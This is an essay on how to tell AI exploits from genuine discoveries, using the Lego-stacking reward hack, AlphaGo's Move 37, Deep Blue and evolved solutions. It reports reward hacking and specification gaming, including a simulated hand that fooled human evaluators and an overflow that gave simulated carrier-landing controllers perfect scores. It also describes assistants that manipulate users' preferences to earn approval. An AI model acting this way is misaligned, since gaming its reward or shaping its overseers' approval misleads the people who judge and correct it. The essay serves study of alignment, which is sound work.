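# When a surprising AI solution wins its designer's approval only after it is explained

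## What it means for a designer's verdict to change after the fact

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. Their designers write an objective, usually as a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The search often turns up something nobody foresaw, and the designers then have to decide whether it is a discovery or a fault. They may later change their minds. An engineer may dismiss a solution at first and praise it a week later, after seeing the result or hearing a colleague explain how it works. An engineer may also come to reject a solution they first admired, for the same reasons.

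Two cases from the research company DeepMind show that final verdicts can differ widely. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. While they were still designing the reward, the arm learned to collect the reward for grasping the brick by turning it upside down. A year earlier, move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the champion Lee Sedol had broken a convention that Go players learn as children. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team, who recalls that players first suspected an operator's mistake and later adopted the idea in their own games.

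Both systems raised their scores in ways their makers had not planned, yet researchers classify the first as an exploit and the second as an achievement. Neither surprise nor the higher score can explain the difference, since the two systems share both.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Exploits are usually distinguished from legitimate solutions by what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in the DeepMind blog post *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare this to a student who copies homework answers and earns the mark without learning the material. On this view, an exploit scores well through a gap in the objective, the rules or the software, against the designer's intent, while a legitimate solution achieves what the designer intended,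 however odd the method.

The Lego case shows how small the gap between the intended and actual reward can be. The reward came in stages: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for getting that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. Popov and colleagues describe the second stage as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That would have been true if the program had measured height sensibly, but at the time it used the wrong reference point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick over raises that face without lifting the brick. The final version of the system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

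Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained on rewards, though many writers, including Dharna and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined it formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, distinguishing the true reward function R from the proxy R̃ on which the system trains. Reward hacking occurs when optimising R̃ leads to poor performance according to R, and a proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on R. This definition is exact only once somebody has supplied R. Designers who had R written down would train on it, but in practice they have their own opinion of the behaviour they see.

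Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". This definition uses the verdict a better-informed designer would give, rather than the one a designer gives before knowing the result or hearing an explanation. Move 37 is therefore not a hack, because the people who took it for a blunder did not yet understand it. By the same definition, a solution can be a hack even if people approve of it. Krakovna and colleagues recount an experiment in which human evaluators watched a simulated hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and the evaluators approved.

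The definition already allows the designer's verdict to change. It does not specify how much she has to understand (the mechanism alone, or also the consequences or the alternatives), or which of her wants count if understanding changes them. An explanation may improve her grasp of the facts and leave her aims the same, or it may change her aims. If her aims change, "would not want" could refer to the designer before the explanation or after it, and the two readings can give opposite answers.

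### One spectrum and no dividing line

Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped brick and Move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum ordered by how correct the specification was. An inventive learning algorithm produces desirable novelty when the specification is correct and gaming when it is faulty. They write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between" the solutions along this spectrum.

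Designers seldom know in advance that a specification is faulty. They find out by watching what it produces and disliking it, so their verdict on the specification follows from their verdict on the solution. Go avoids this circularity because its rules determine who has won, and winning was the whole task, but brick-stacking has no such rules. To rule out the flip, Krakovna and colleagues would require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the top of the other brick. They note that such a condition is easy to miss.

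A verdict also depends on the designer's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone testing a learning algorithm can take specification gaming as a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to do exactly what the objective required. It is not a good sign to someone who wants bricks stacked. These two people may agree on every fact about the flipped brick and still disagree about its worth, and someone who moves from the first job to the second may reverse their verdict without learning anything new.

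Six years on, Dharna and colleagues, with Krakovna among the co-authors, still write that optimisation "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". Labelling has improved for loopholes that people already know about. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two AI judges agreed on whether an agent had hacked the reward in 87% to 98% of runs, depending on the agent. Agreement was generally lower in *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), which compares human labels with an AI judge's on 400 attempts by a coding agent at a software benchmark. Human and AI agreed in 87.8% of cases on whether the agent had tried an exploit and in 82.3% on whether it had succeeded. In one setting, agreement about success fell to 70%, mainly because the AI judge reported successful exploits where the humans found none. These figures measure how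 consistently two judges apply a label. Researchers who plant a shortcut have decided beforehand what counts as cheating, but nobody has made that decision about a solution that nobody anticipated.

### When a verdict can come, and what can change it

A designer can judge a solution at several moments, knowing different things at each. Before the action, the designer can only predict what it will do. Farquhar and colleagues propose training AI systems on approval given at this stage, called advance approval, and keeping observed outcomes out of the reward. Advance approval would probably have ruled out Move 37, whose value, they say, no human overseer could have predicted. An overseer is the person or model whose judgement determines whether an AI system's behaviour is rewarded or accepted. When the overseer first sees the behaviour, its result is still unknown, as it was for Go commentators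 while the game was going on.

An overseer who has seen the outcome knows whether a solution worked, but not necessarily whether it was a good idea. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from nuclear fusion. DeepMind and physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a controller for the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. The first successful version held the plasma stable for two seconds. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, remembers the physicists looking at the results "in awe". It then emerged that the controller had used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that it was a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

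Another source of approval is an explanation, in which somebody, possibly the AI system itself, argues for the solution and gives the overseer reasons as well as results. An explanation can also come before the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain an action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make it easier for a single bad action to win approval. The last source is later checking, which means the overseer no longer depends on impressions or on the explainer's word. Dharna and colleagues list independent replication, mathematical proof, experimental validation and expert scrutiny as checks for scientific results.

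Between any two of these moments, three things may have changed. The overseer may know more facts, as the physicists did once they saw which coils were in use. The overseer may instead have yielded to persuasion that has little to do with the solution's merits. Approval is manufactured if the same explanation would also have won it for a bad solution. Or the overseer's own standards may have moved. These changes can look identical from outside because each ends in approval.

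Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate a change of standards with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health does this better than nagging her about food. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely content. "Final Alice" endorses what the assistant did, while "initial Alice" would have found it horrifying. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the assistant's designers should have used, and find a weakness in each. Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, even when the person has good reason to outgrow them. Judging by the final preferences leaves the system free to shape them.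 Treating a single set of preferences as the correct one requires somebody to decide which set that is.

### Approval as evidence, and approval as what makes a solution acceptable

Much of the disagreement about later verdicts comes from two uses of the word "approval". Sometimes approval is fallible evidence that the solution delivers what the designer wanted all along. At other times the approval itself makes the solution acceptable, just as an owner's permission turns a trespasser into a guest.

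Permission normally comes before an act, but the law also recognizes approval given afterwards. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, guidance on agency law from a US federal appeals court, a person becomes liable for what a supposed agent did in their name if they later consciously decide to approve it, with full knowledge of the relevant events. The act then takes effect "as if originally authorized". Ratification transfers responsibility for the act but does not make it a wise one. Moral philosophers dispute whether later approval can do more than that. Eric Chwang argues that consent after an intervention can sometimes make it permissible, just as prior consent can, for example in research on emergency patients. Others reply that approval after the event is closer to forgiveness and does not count as consent.

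Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a mathematical counterpart of this distinction, for an agent that learns what to aim at while it is already acting. In their example a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy: it yields a reward of 10, the doctor's a reward of 1. Suppose that the parents agree with each other, though the child does not know on what. Asking either parent then uncovers a fact that was there before the question, and Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. In symbols, the probability of a reward function R after a history h of actions and answers is

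P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history matters only for what it reveals about the environment. Now suppose that the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child settles the answer by choosing whom to ask, and the process is "riggable".

A process may be open to abuse even if nobody can bias its average outcome. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent. A coin toss decides its colour, and normally it is rewarded when that colour wins. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards but not the colours. Whether or not it swaps, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white victory. But an agent that swaps is rewarded for losing, which is far easier than winning.

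If a designer would reach the same verdict after hearing any accurate account of a solution, then explaining the solution to her reveals something about what she wants. If her verdict depends on which accurate account she hears, then whoever chooses the account determines her verdict. An AI system that explains its own work may be making that choice.

A reversal is therefore least worrying when new facts caused it and the approval serves as evidence that the solution fits the designer's original intention. Go players wanted to win both before and after Move 37, and they learned that the move helped. The physicists in Lausanne wanted an intact reactor throughout but had never specified this for the controller. If persuasion caused the reversal instead, the approval is poor evidence, but the solution can still be checked against the original intention. Even if someone had persuaded the Lego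 team to admire the flipped brick, the bricks would still not have been stacked.

Persuasion does more damage when the designer's approval is what makes the solution acceptable, because there may be no further fact that could show the approval to be mistaken. The law of ratification guards against this by requiring full knowledge, so approval won by hiding something does not count. That requirement offers less protection against a change of standards, since a person can know every relevant event and still have come to want something new. Such a change is often innocent, because designers are entitled to find a use for a result they never asked for. It stops being innocent when the system being judged caused the change, especially if its training rewards it for doing so.

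Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example of that last case. Bob rates each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but one exposure converts him, and as a believer he rates each further one at +100. A system rewarded with Bob's current rating at every step loses 100 once and gains 100 each time after that, so converting him yields a positive total from the third step onwards. If only Bob's final opinion counts, the total is positive even with just one step. A system's score also doesn't show how the system earned it. In a hypothetical example from Krakovna and colleagues, a traffic system can earn a high reward by giving drivers good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

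## Move 37 and other game moves whose reputation changed

Move 37 is the best-documented case of experts taking an AI system's choice for a blunder and soon afterwards praising it. Such a reversal is also easier to study in Go, because nobody disputed that the aim was to win. AlphaGo played the move in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. It had won the first game the day before. It played black in the second, and Aja Huang of DeepMind placed its stones on the board.

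### The shoulder hit and the first reactions

Go players take turns putting stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. Territory near the edge is the easiest to surround because the edge closes off one side, and the outer four lines hold 240 of the board's 361 points. Lee had just put a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge to claim that side. AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to his and nearer the centre, on the fifth line. A shoulder hit presses the opponent towards the edge and gains influence over the centre in return. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, which leaves the opponent only a thin strip of territory. Against a fourth-line stone the strip is wider, and the usual teaching is that the attacker gives away too much.

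The computer scientist Ken Regan, in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), describes watching the game live and taking the stone for a beginner's move that would let Lee wall off the whole right side. Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English and holds the top professional rank of nine dan, suspected a transmission error. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, Redmond calls the move very surprising, and his co-host Chris Garlock says he thought it was a mistake. One commentator says he cannot yet tell whether it is good or bad. Another cannot tell either but is delighted, saying, "That's the kind of move that you play go for."

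Some professionals may have been harsher. A contributor to *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread begun by emeraldemon, had seen comments saying that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals laughed at a move in the game and rated it well below the top level, but was not sure that the move was move 37. Another contributor recalled that the Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki had played similar moves even higher on the board when building a large centre, and thought he would probably have approved. The idea therefore had some precedent, though the commentators did not think of it.

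Fan Hui, the European champion, was also watching. He had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and had then joined DeepMind's team as an adviser. In the film he recalls being shocked and certain that the move was bad, although he couldn't say why. As he kept looking, he began to think that perhaps the move was bad for a human, "but for AlphaGo, why not?" He then describes the stone as connecting all the black stones already on the board into a network. Cade Metz, who covered the match from Seoul for *Wired*, also reported that Fan found the move odd at first and then beautiful. Fan's view evidently changed quickly, but the film mixes interviews with live footage, so it doesn't show exactly how long the change took.

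According to the film, Lee was outside smoking when Huang placed the stone, but Regan says he left his chair after seeing it. Fan says in the film that Lee would normally have thought for a minute or two but took more than 12. Regan says he used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes. Both figures could be right if Lee's clock ran for a while before he came back. Lee defended the upper side of his position instead of walling off the right, as Regan had expected.

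The game lasted nearly five hours, and Lee resigned after 211 moves. He told reporters that he had never felt he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Google's running log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), records that Redmond, who had suspected an error, now spoke of a "beautiful, innovative game". On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee says that he had thought of the program as merely a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move, and concludes, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

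### How AlphaGo chose the move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network assigned a probability to every legal move in a position. It first learned to predict the human player's next move in about 100,000 games by strong amateurs, downloaded from the internet. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. The search explored possible continuations, using the policy network to select moves and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions.

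In the version that DeepMind published shortly before the match, each simulated line of play started from the current position and went down the tree of possible moves. At each position s the search chose the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move, often called its prior. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move from that position, N(s) is the number that have tried any move from it, and c is a constant. Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that tried the move. When a simulation reached a new position, the program combined the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end, then used the combined value to update Q for every move leading to that position. After many thousands of simulations, it played the move it had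 tried most often.

The prior has the most influence on a move that the search has hardly tried. If two moves have had equally few trials, one with a prior of 0.0001 gets a thousandth of the exploration bonus of one with a prior of 0.1. As trials accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on each move's average result. A low prior therefore delays a move but doesn't rule it out. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as giving a speed of 10,000 positions a second. AlphaGo spent more than a minute on each move in the first game, enough time for some 600,000 positions. Even if the search had divided them strictly by the prior, a move with a prior of one in ten thousand would have received about 60, enough for a good result to make the search try it more. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo as a doctoral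 student, explained in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the search starts from human-like preferences but can override them when it finds moves that lead to better outcomes.

A Google post at the end of the match put the chance that a human would play Move 37 at one in ten thousand. DeepMind's page calls this the chance "of being used", which a reader could easily mistake for AlphaGo's own confidence in the move. AlphaGo played the move despite the low estimate. The figure is a network's estimate for a rare event rather than a count of games, and the network learned mainly from strong amateurs, so the figure is weak evidence about what a professional of Lee's rank might have considered.

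Chance may have played a part in the discovery. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that several stages of the training involved randomness. A second training run could therefore have produced a program that chose somewhat different moves.

### What changed the experts' minds

AlphaGo output a point on the board without giving reasons, and only the DeepMind team could see the winning chances that went with it. Regan notes that an AlphaGo developer discussed the move on air before the third game, but the developer explained how the program had arrived at it, not why it was good Go.

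Fan changed his mind during the game, so the result cannot have persuaded him. He saw connections between the stones that he had missed at first, which is a reason based on the position itself. But "for AlphaGo, why not?" is deference to a strong player. The program had beaten him five times and had beaten Lee the day before. If an unknown amateur had played the same stone, Fan might not have looked at it long enough to change his mind. A strong record is a sensible reason to look again, although it would also have justified a second look at a bad move by AlphaGo.

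Most of the public praise came after AlphaGo had won, along with reconstructions of why the move had worked. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), published the day after the game, was one of the earliest. Anders Kierulf, who develops Go software, starts from a small probing exchange at move 15. Professionals usually play such a probe much later, and never without first extending along the bottom of the board. In Kierulf's account, the stone AlphaGo added at move 29 and the shoulder hit at move 37 made the earlier probe work. Black even ended up with about ten points of territory in the area.

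Kierulf's reading can be checked on the board and may well be right, but it is harder to know whether it explains why AlphaGo preferred the move. The main developer of KataGo, a later and much stronger Go program, doubts that anyone can usefully put the reason into words. He says the tactics after Move 37 are fairly simple, and the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be valuable 50 or 100 moves later. He thinks modern professionals could have better intuitions about this, mostly from practising with programs and only slightly from explanations. If he is right, the reconstructions did more to help people accept the move than to teach them when to play it.

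Go players changed their verdicts on move 37. The designers had little to reverse, since they could not judge the move. During the fifth game, when another odd sequence had them worried, one of them admitted that "none of us know Go well enough" to judge what AlphaGo was doing, according to Coconote's transcript. They relied on the commentators, the program's estimates and finally the score. Fan was an adviser to the team, and DeepMind and Google published much of the later praise, so the people who approved of the move were not entirely independent. The game's result did not depend on their opinions, but it reflected all 211 moves together.

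### Was the move "pivotal"?

DeepMind's page calls Move 37 "pivotal" and credits it with helping to win the game. Hassabis (2026) goes further in *From games to biology and beyond*, writing that the move "proved to be decisive" because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, he argues that a move is truly creative only if it is effective, since anyone can play an original move at random. He cites Move 37's "decisive role" as proof of its creativity.

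People were less sure that week that move 37 had decided the game. The British Go Association reported that it was "apparently" the turning point. Regan wrote the next day that it "did not win the game", citing an expert commentary that judged Lee to be ahead for several stretches afterwards. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime. Lee first said that he never felt he was leading, then said two days later that he had missed chances in the second game. Both statements can be true, since a player can have chances without noticing them, but they do not suggest that move 37 decided the game. Maddison said that decisive moves in Go are generally hard to identify.

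Regan also thought the question was hard to settle in 2016, because AlphaGo had apparently become the strongest judge of the position and anyone who doubted the commentators could check only with AlphaGo. Later programs removed that difficulty. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), which presents KataGo's analysis of the game, reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's main developer has since written that a recent version of its network gives the move a prior probability of about 25%, before any search. He adds that the evaluation hardly changes over this move and the next two or three, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options of about equal value.

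The 0.01% and 25% figures measure different things, so the rise is not a complete vindication of the move. AlphaGo's prior predicted human moves, while KataGo's network learned from the program's own games and predicts what its own search will prefer. The 25% therefore shows that the shoulder hit is now a natural move for a strong program, but not how many people would play it.

The flat evaluation also needs some care. If an engine judges a position perfectly, the value of the position is already the value of its best move:

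V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a).

Playing the best move therefore leaves the evaluation unchanged, and only a mistake can lower it. A flat evaluation after Move 37 is what any sound move should produce, however brilliant. A better measure of the move's importance is the gap between its Q and that of the best alternative. According to KataGo's developer, this gap was small, so AlphaGo could have played a more ordinary move and stood about as well, which weakens the case for calling Move 37 "decisive". The first verdict, that the move was a blunder, was still wrong, but the later praise gave the move too much credit for the win. Crediting it because a win followed would be outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result.

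Move 37 may nevertheless have contributed to the win by using up Lee's time. Lee spent more than 15 minutes on his answer, and late in the game he had to play each move within a minute. Regan thought he stumbled for lack of time, and Yoo placed the losing mistakes in the same phase. If the lost minutes mattered, the move helped AlphaGo because it was strange, and a strange but mediocre move might have taken Lee just as long to answer. None of the accounts shows that he would have played the ending better with more time. Hassabis's test of creativity is therefore ambiguous about what counts as effective. The move was sound, but there is little evidence that it won the game.

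### Apparent blunders in the other games

Commentators also changed their minds about the AlphaGo moves they called slack. A slack move looks lazy because another move seems better, often one that would take more territory. During the second game, Thore Graepel of the AlphaGo team explained on the commentary that AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so a slow-looking move could be a sign that its estimated chances were good. One speaker in the film concludes that players had been using the score as a proxy for the chance of winning.

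This reversal came about because Graepel accurately explained AlphaGo's objective to the commentators, and viewers could then test his account against the following games. His explanation could also be misused, since anyone who knows that AlphaGo ignores the margin of victory can excuse a real mistake as a slack move, provided AlphaGo goes on to win.

It is still unclear whether one sequence in the fifth game was a mistake. DeepMind published commentaries on all five games that September, including the assessments AlphaGo made during play, as Garlock reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016). Gu Li, the champion who, according to forum gossip, had laughed at a move in the second game, was one of the experts who worked on them. Fan (2016), in *Game 5*, describes how AlphaGo, playing White, made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 after which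 a group of its stones died. Observers wondered whether it had blundered. Fan checked the data and found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed.

The dead stones turned out to have some use, because Lee could not refute AlphaGo's next move, at 60, without bringing them back to life. The same move would have failed earlier in the game. By move 68 AlphaGo's estimate had passed 70%. Fan nonetheless calls the exchange foolish by the human standard of seeking the best move, and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game. Redmond also thought AlphaGo had gone wrong in this area, though the British Go Association's report puts the loss at only about five points. Fan suspects that Lee's pleasure at his unexpected gain made him too cautious at move 79, which Fan thinks Lee may have regretted more than any other move in the match.

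The experts agreed easily about another move in the same game. Fan writes that AlphaGo's jump at move 40 had surpassed their imagination, but "having seen it, we all agreed it was the right one". He supports this with a diagram showing how the stone loosely linked White's groups on both sides of the board. Experts can evidently approve a surprising move without waiting for the result.

AlphaGo's estimates cannot settle disputes of this kind. A win rate that stays level after an apparent blunder shows that the result did not change the program's evaluation of the game. That evaluation might still be wrong, as it was in the fourth game.

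### Lee's Move 78

Lee won the fourth game on 13 March with a move whose reputation came to match that of Move 37. AlphaGo, playing Black, had built a large framework in the centre, and the commentators could find no good move for White there. After several minutes' thought, Lee wedged a stone between Black's stones near the middle of the board. According to Google's match log, AlphaGo then made a mistake at move 79. Its play became so strange that Lee looked confused, and it resigned after move 180. Redmond called Lee's move "really brilliant". Gu Li compared it to a god's, and DeepMind's page still lists it as "God's Touch".

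Lee's move 78 in game 4 also had a prior of about one in ten thousand. In the film, a member of the team reads out the figure as 0.007%, or roughly one in 14,000. DeepMind's page calls the two moves equally unlikely and inventive, but the low prior had opposite effects in the two games. Move 37 was AlphaGo's own option, so its search could correct the prior by trying the move. Move 78 was a possible reply by the opponent. A contributor to the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* explained that while AlphaGo was still building its centre, its search was unlikely to spend many simulations on a reply with such a low prior, so the program would have had little earlier analysis to draw on when Lee played it.

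The team discussed the loss right after the game. One member reasoned that if AlphaGo had thought it was winning but could not convert the win, it had not really been winning. That follows only if AlphaGo played correctly from then on, and it may instead have been winning and answered Lee's move badly. *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016) raised this possibility on the day of the game. It asked whether Lee would have had anything better than a doubtful fight for survival if AlphaGo had answered on the point next to the one it chose. Later analysis found that AlphaGo did have an adequate answer.

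Lee later described Move 78 more modestly than his admirers did. After he retired in 2019, he said that it was "not a move that should be countered straightforwardly", according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Courthouse News. He attributed the win to a bug in the program's response to his "tricky" play. Calling the move "divine" was wrong if the word meant that it worked against any defence. Still, Lee had found a practical chance that nobody else saw, against an opponent that was weak in such positions, and it won him the game. Although Move 78 was less sound than Move 37, it has a far better claim to have decided its game.

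### Deep Blue's rook move

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue earned admiration for a chess move that apparently had no reasoning behind it. It was losing the first game of its rematch with the world champion, Garry Kasparov, when on its 44th move it played a rook move that did nothing to delay defeat. It resigned after Kasparov's next move. Looking for a reason, Kasparov and his helpers examined a more natural rook move, found that it also lost after a long forced sequence, and inferred that Deep Blue had seen that far ahead and rejected it.

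Murray Campbell, one of the machine's makers, later gave a different account to the writer Nate Silver, who published it in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Campbell said a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it played a random legal one. If he was right, the rook move was as pointless as it had first seemed, and people were mistaken to admire it.

Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon showed to be a draw, and went on to lose the match. Silver suggests that Kasparov had overestimated the machine's foresight and was unsettled by it, which Kasparov denies. Regan, who studies the quality of chess play statistically, estimates that against Deep Blue, Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual level. Under the standard rating formula, a player who drops 200 points against a previously equal opponent can expect to score about 24% of the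 available points instead of 50%. Regan's estimate covers more than the play that followed the rook move, so it cannot show that the move caused the decline.

Kasparov's team was right that the alternative lost, but wrongly assumed that the machine had chosen its move for that reason. Further analysis of the position could not have corrected them, because the rook move would have been the same whether the program chose it at random or after deep calculation. They needed to know what had happened inside the program, and only its makers could have told them.

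## Evolved and machine-designed solutions mistaken for bugs, and bugs mistaken for solutions

Outside games such as Go, engineers usually have only a score they defined themselves, often calculated by a simulator they also wrote. They can't tell from a surprisingly high score alone whether the search has found a good design or a flaw in the measurement. Evolutionary computation, which develops designs and programs by trial and selection, has a long record of finding both.

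An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones. A fitness function, which does the same job as a reward, scores each one. The algorithm copies the high scorers, randomly changes the copies or combines parts of two parents, scores the offspring, and repeats this for many generations.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes about such searches, chosen from 90 that researchers had sent in. They cover badly specified fitness functions and bugs that the searches exposed, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resemble living things. All the anecdotes involve surprise, but researchers changed their verdict on the result in only some of them.

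### A program with too few rules

The closest case to Move 37 comes from Babak Hodjat, whose team suspected a fault in a solution that turned out to be correct. He was testing EC-Star, a platform for distributed computation, on the multiplexer problem. A multiplexer is a kind of switch. Some of its inputs form an address, and the output must copy whichever data input the address picks out. With k address bits there are 2^k data inputs, so the number of possible input patterns is

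2^(k + 2^k),

which comes to 64 for two address bits and 2,048 for three. The evolved solutions were sets of logical rules, and they had fewer rules than the task seemed to require.

The experimenters thought evolution had found an exploit and expected to trace it to a bug in the fitness calculation. They tested the solution on every possible case, and to their confusion it was right every time. They understood why only after examining the code. The solution relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules. For example, if an engine tries rules from the top and stops at the first one that applies, it reaches the second rule only when the first does not apply, so the solution can use fewer rules.

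The exhaustive test showed that the solution was correct before anyone could explain it. The explanation might have revived the suspicion, because the solution depends on a feature of the engine that nobody meant it to use, and it could fail on an engine with a different order. Lehman and colleagues write that the system "exploited" the order, yet they list the case among valid solutions. That seems right, since the objective was to forward the correct signal and did not include portability.

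Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they used a simulator to build up a stock of different gaits in advance. Their algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One combination was 0% for all six feet. The team assumed that no gait could satisfy it, but the algorithm found one. When they watched the video, they saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air.

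The flip resembles the Lego arm's trick of turning the brick over. The robot met a condition about its feet by turning upside down, and the scoring helped by ignoring the first few tenths of a second, and therefore the robot's starting position. But the team had used foot contact only to encourage variety, and a robot with broken legs may well need a gait that doesn't use its feet. The elbow walk served the purpose behind the condition instead of defeating it as the flipped brick did.

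Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections of small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors. They wanted to see whether evolution would arrive at a well-known design by Valentino Braitenberg, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, steering the robot towards a light. Some of their robots backed into the light instead, and others spun towards it in loops. The spinning design looks inefficient, but it still worked at high motor speeds, where Braitenberg's could not adjust quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often.

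The analysis also showed that evolution had favoured spinning because a great many settings of the connections produce it, while few achieve the delicate balance that the classic design needs. This explains how the solution arose but not whether it is good, since bad solutions can be easy to find too. The evidence in favour of spinning is how the robots performed at speed and in corners.

### High scores that fell apart

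In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving control software for a system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator and found an arithmetic overflow, which made numbers too large for the computer's memory roll over to zero. A controller that braked with enormous force could therefore make the simulator record zero force, and the fitness function then gave it a perfect score for protecting the aircraft and the pilot.

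Feldt was suspicious almost from the start, so the case reversed the score more than his opinion. Hodjat's team also felt that a result was too good to be true. Further investigation in each case showed that Feldt was right and Hodjat's team was wrong.

When Peter Krcah watched his highest-scoring simulated jumpers, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. He was breeding creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible, and he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah switched to measuring the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. By this measure, the jumps of some very tall creatures appeared nearly ten times better. These creatures had a few large blocks for a head,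 on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, so that the foot ended up high in the air.

Krcah's new measure had the same weakness as the one in the Lego experiment. The whole body is at least as high above the ground as its lowest part, but only while that part remains the lowest.

Marc Schoenauer's team tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. It scored each candidate layout by a standard geological criterion based on how the waves align. Evolution produced layouts with very high scores, and the team was delighted because it could not tell by looking that they were wrong. Then an expert examined the layouts, which were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and declared that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could consider them a solution.

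This is the collection's clearest example of approval turning into rejection. The team had wanted a realistic picture of the rock all along, and the expert supplied knowledge that the team lacked and so had not built into its fitness function. Lehman and colleagues observe that experts often leave such knowledge out of a fitness function because they don't think of the ridiculous solutions it would exclude.

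### Praise for ingenuity and endorsement for the task

Researchers often enjoy an exploit even when they have no use for it. Lehman and colleagues call evolution creative in the sense that it produces things both original and effective, a standard close to the test Hassabis applied to Move 37. Feldt's overflow meets that standard if "effective" means raising the score, although it would have been disastrous on a real carrier. Researchers can therefore praise a solution's ingenuity while refusing to endorse it for its task, and only the endorsement bears on whether the solution is legitimate.

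Feldt's exploit later proved valuable because it suggested another use for evolutionary search. If the search is good at finding conditions that break a simulator, engineers can use it deliberately to find faults in software. Feldt developed this idea in later work, and also proposed using evolution to help engineers refine their requirements. Other researchers have since recognised his papers as important early contributions to what is now called search-based software engineering. The overflow was still useless for landing aircraft, and its later value in finding faults is no reason to reclassify it as a legitimate braking system.

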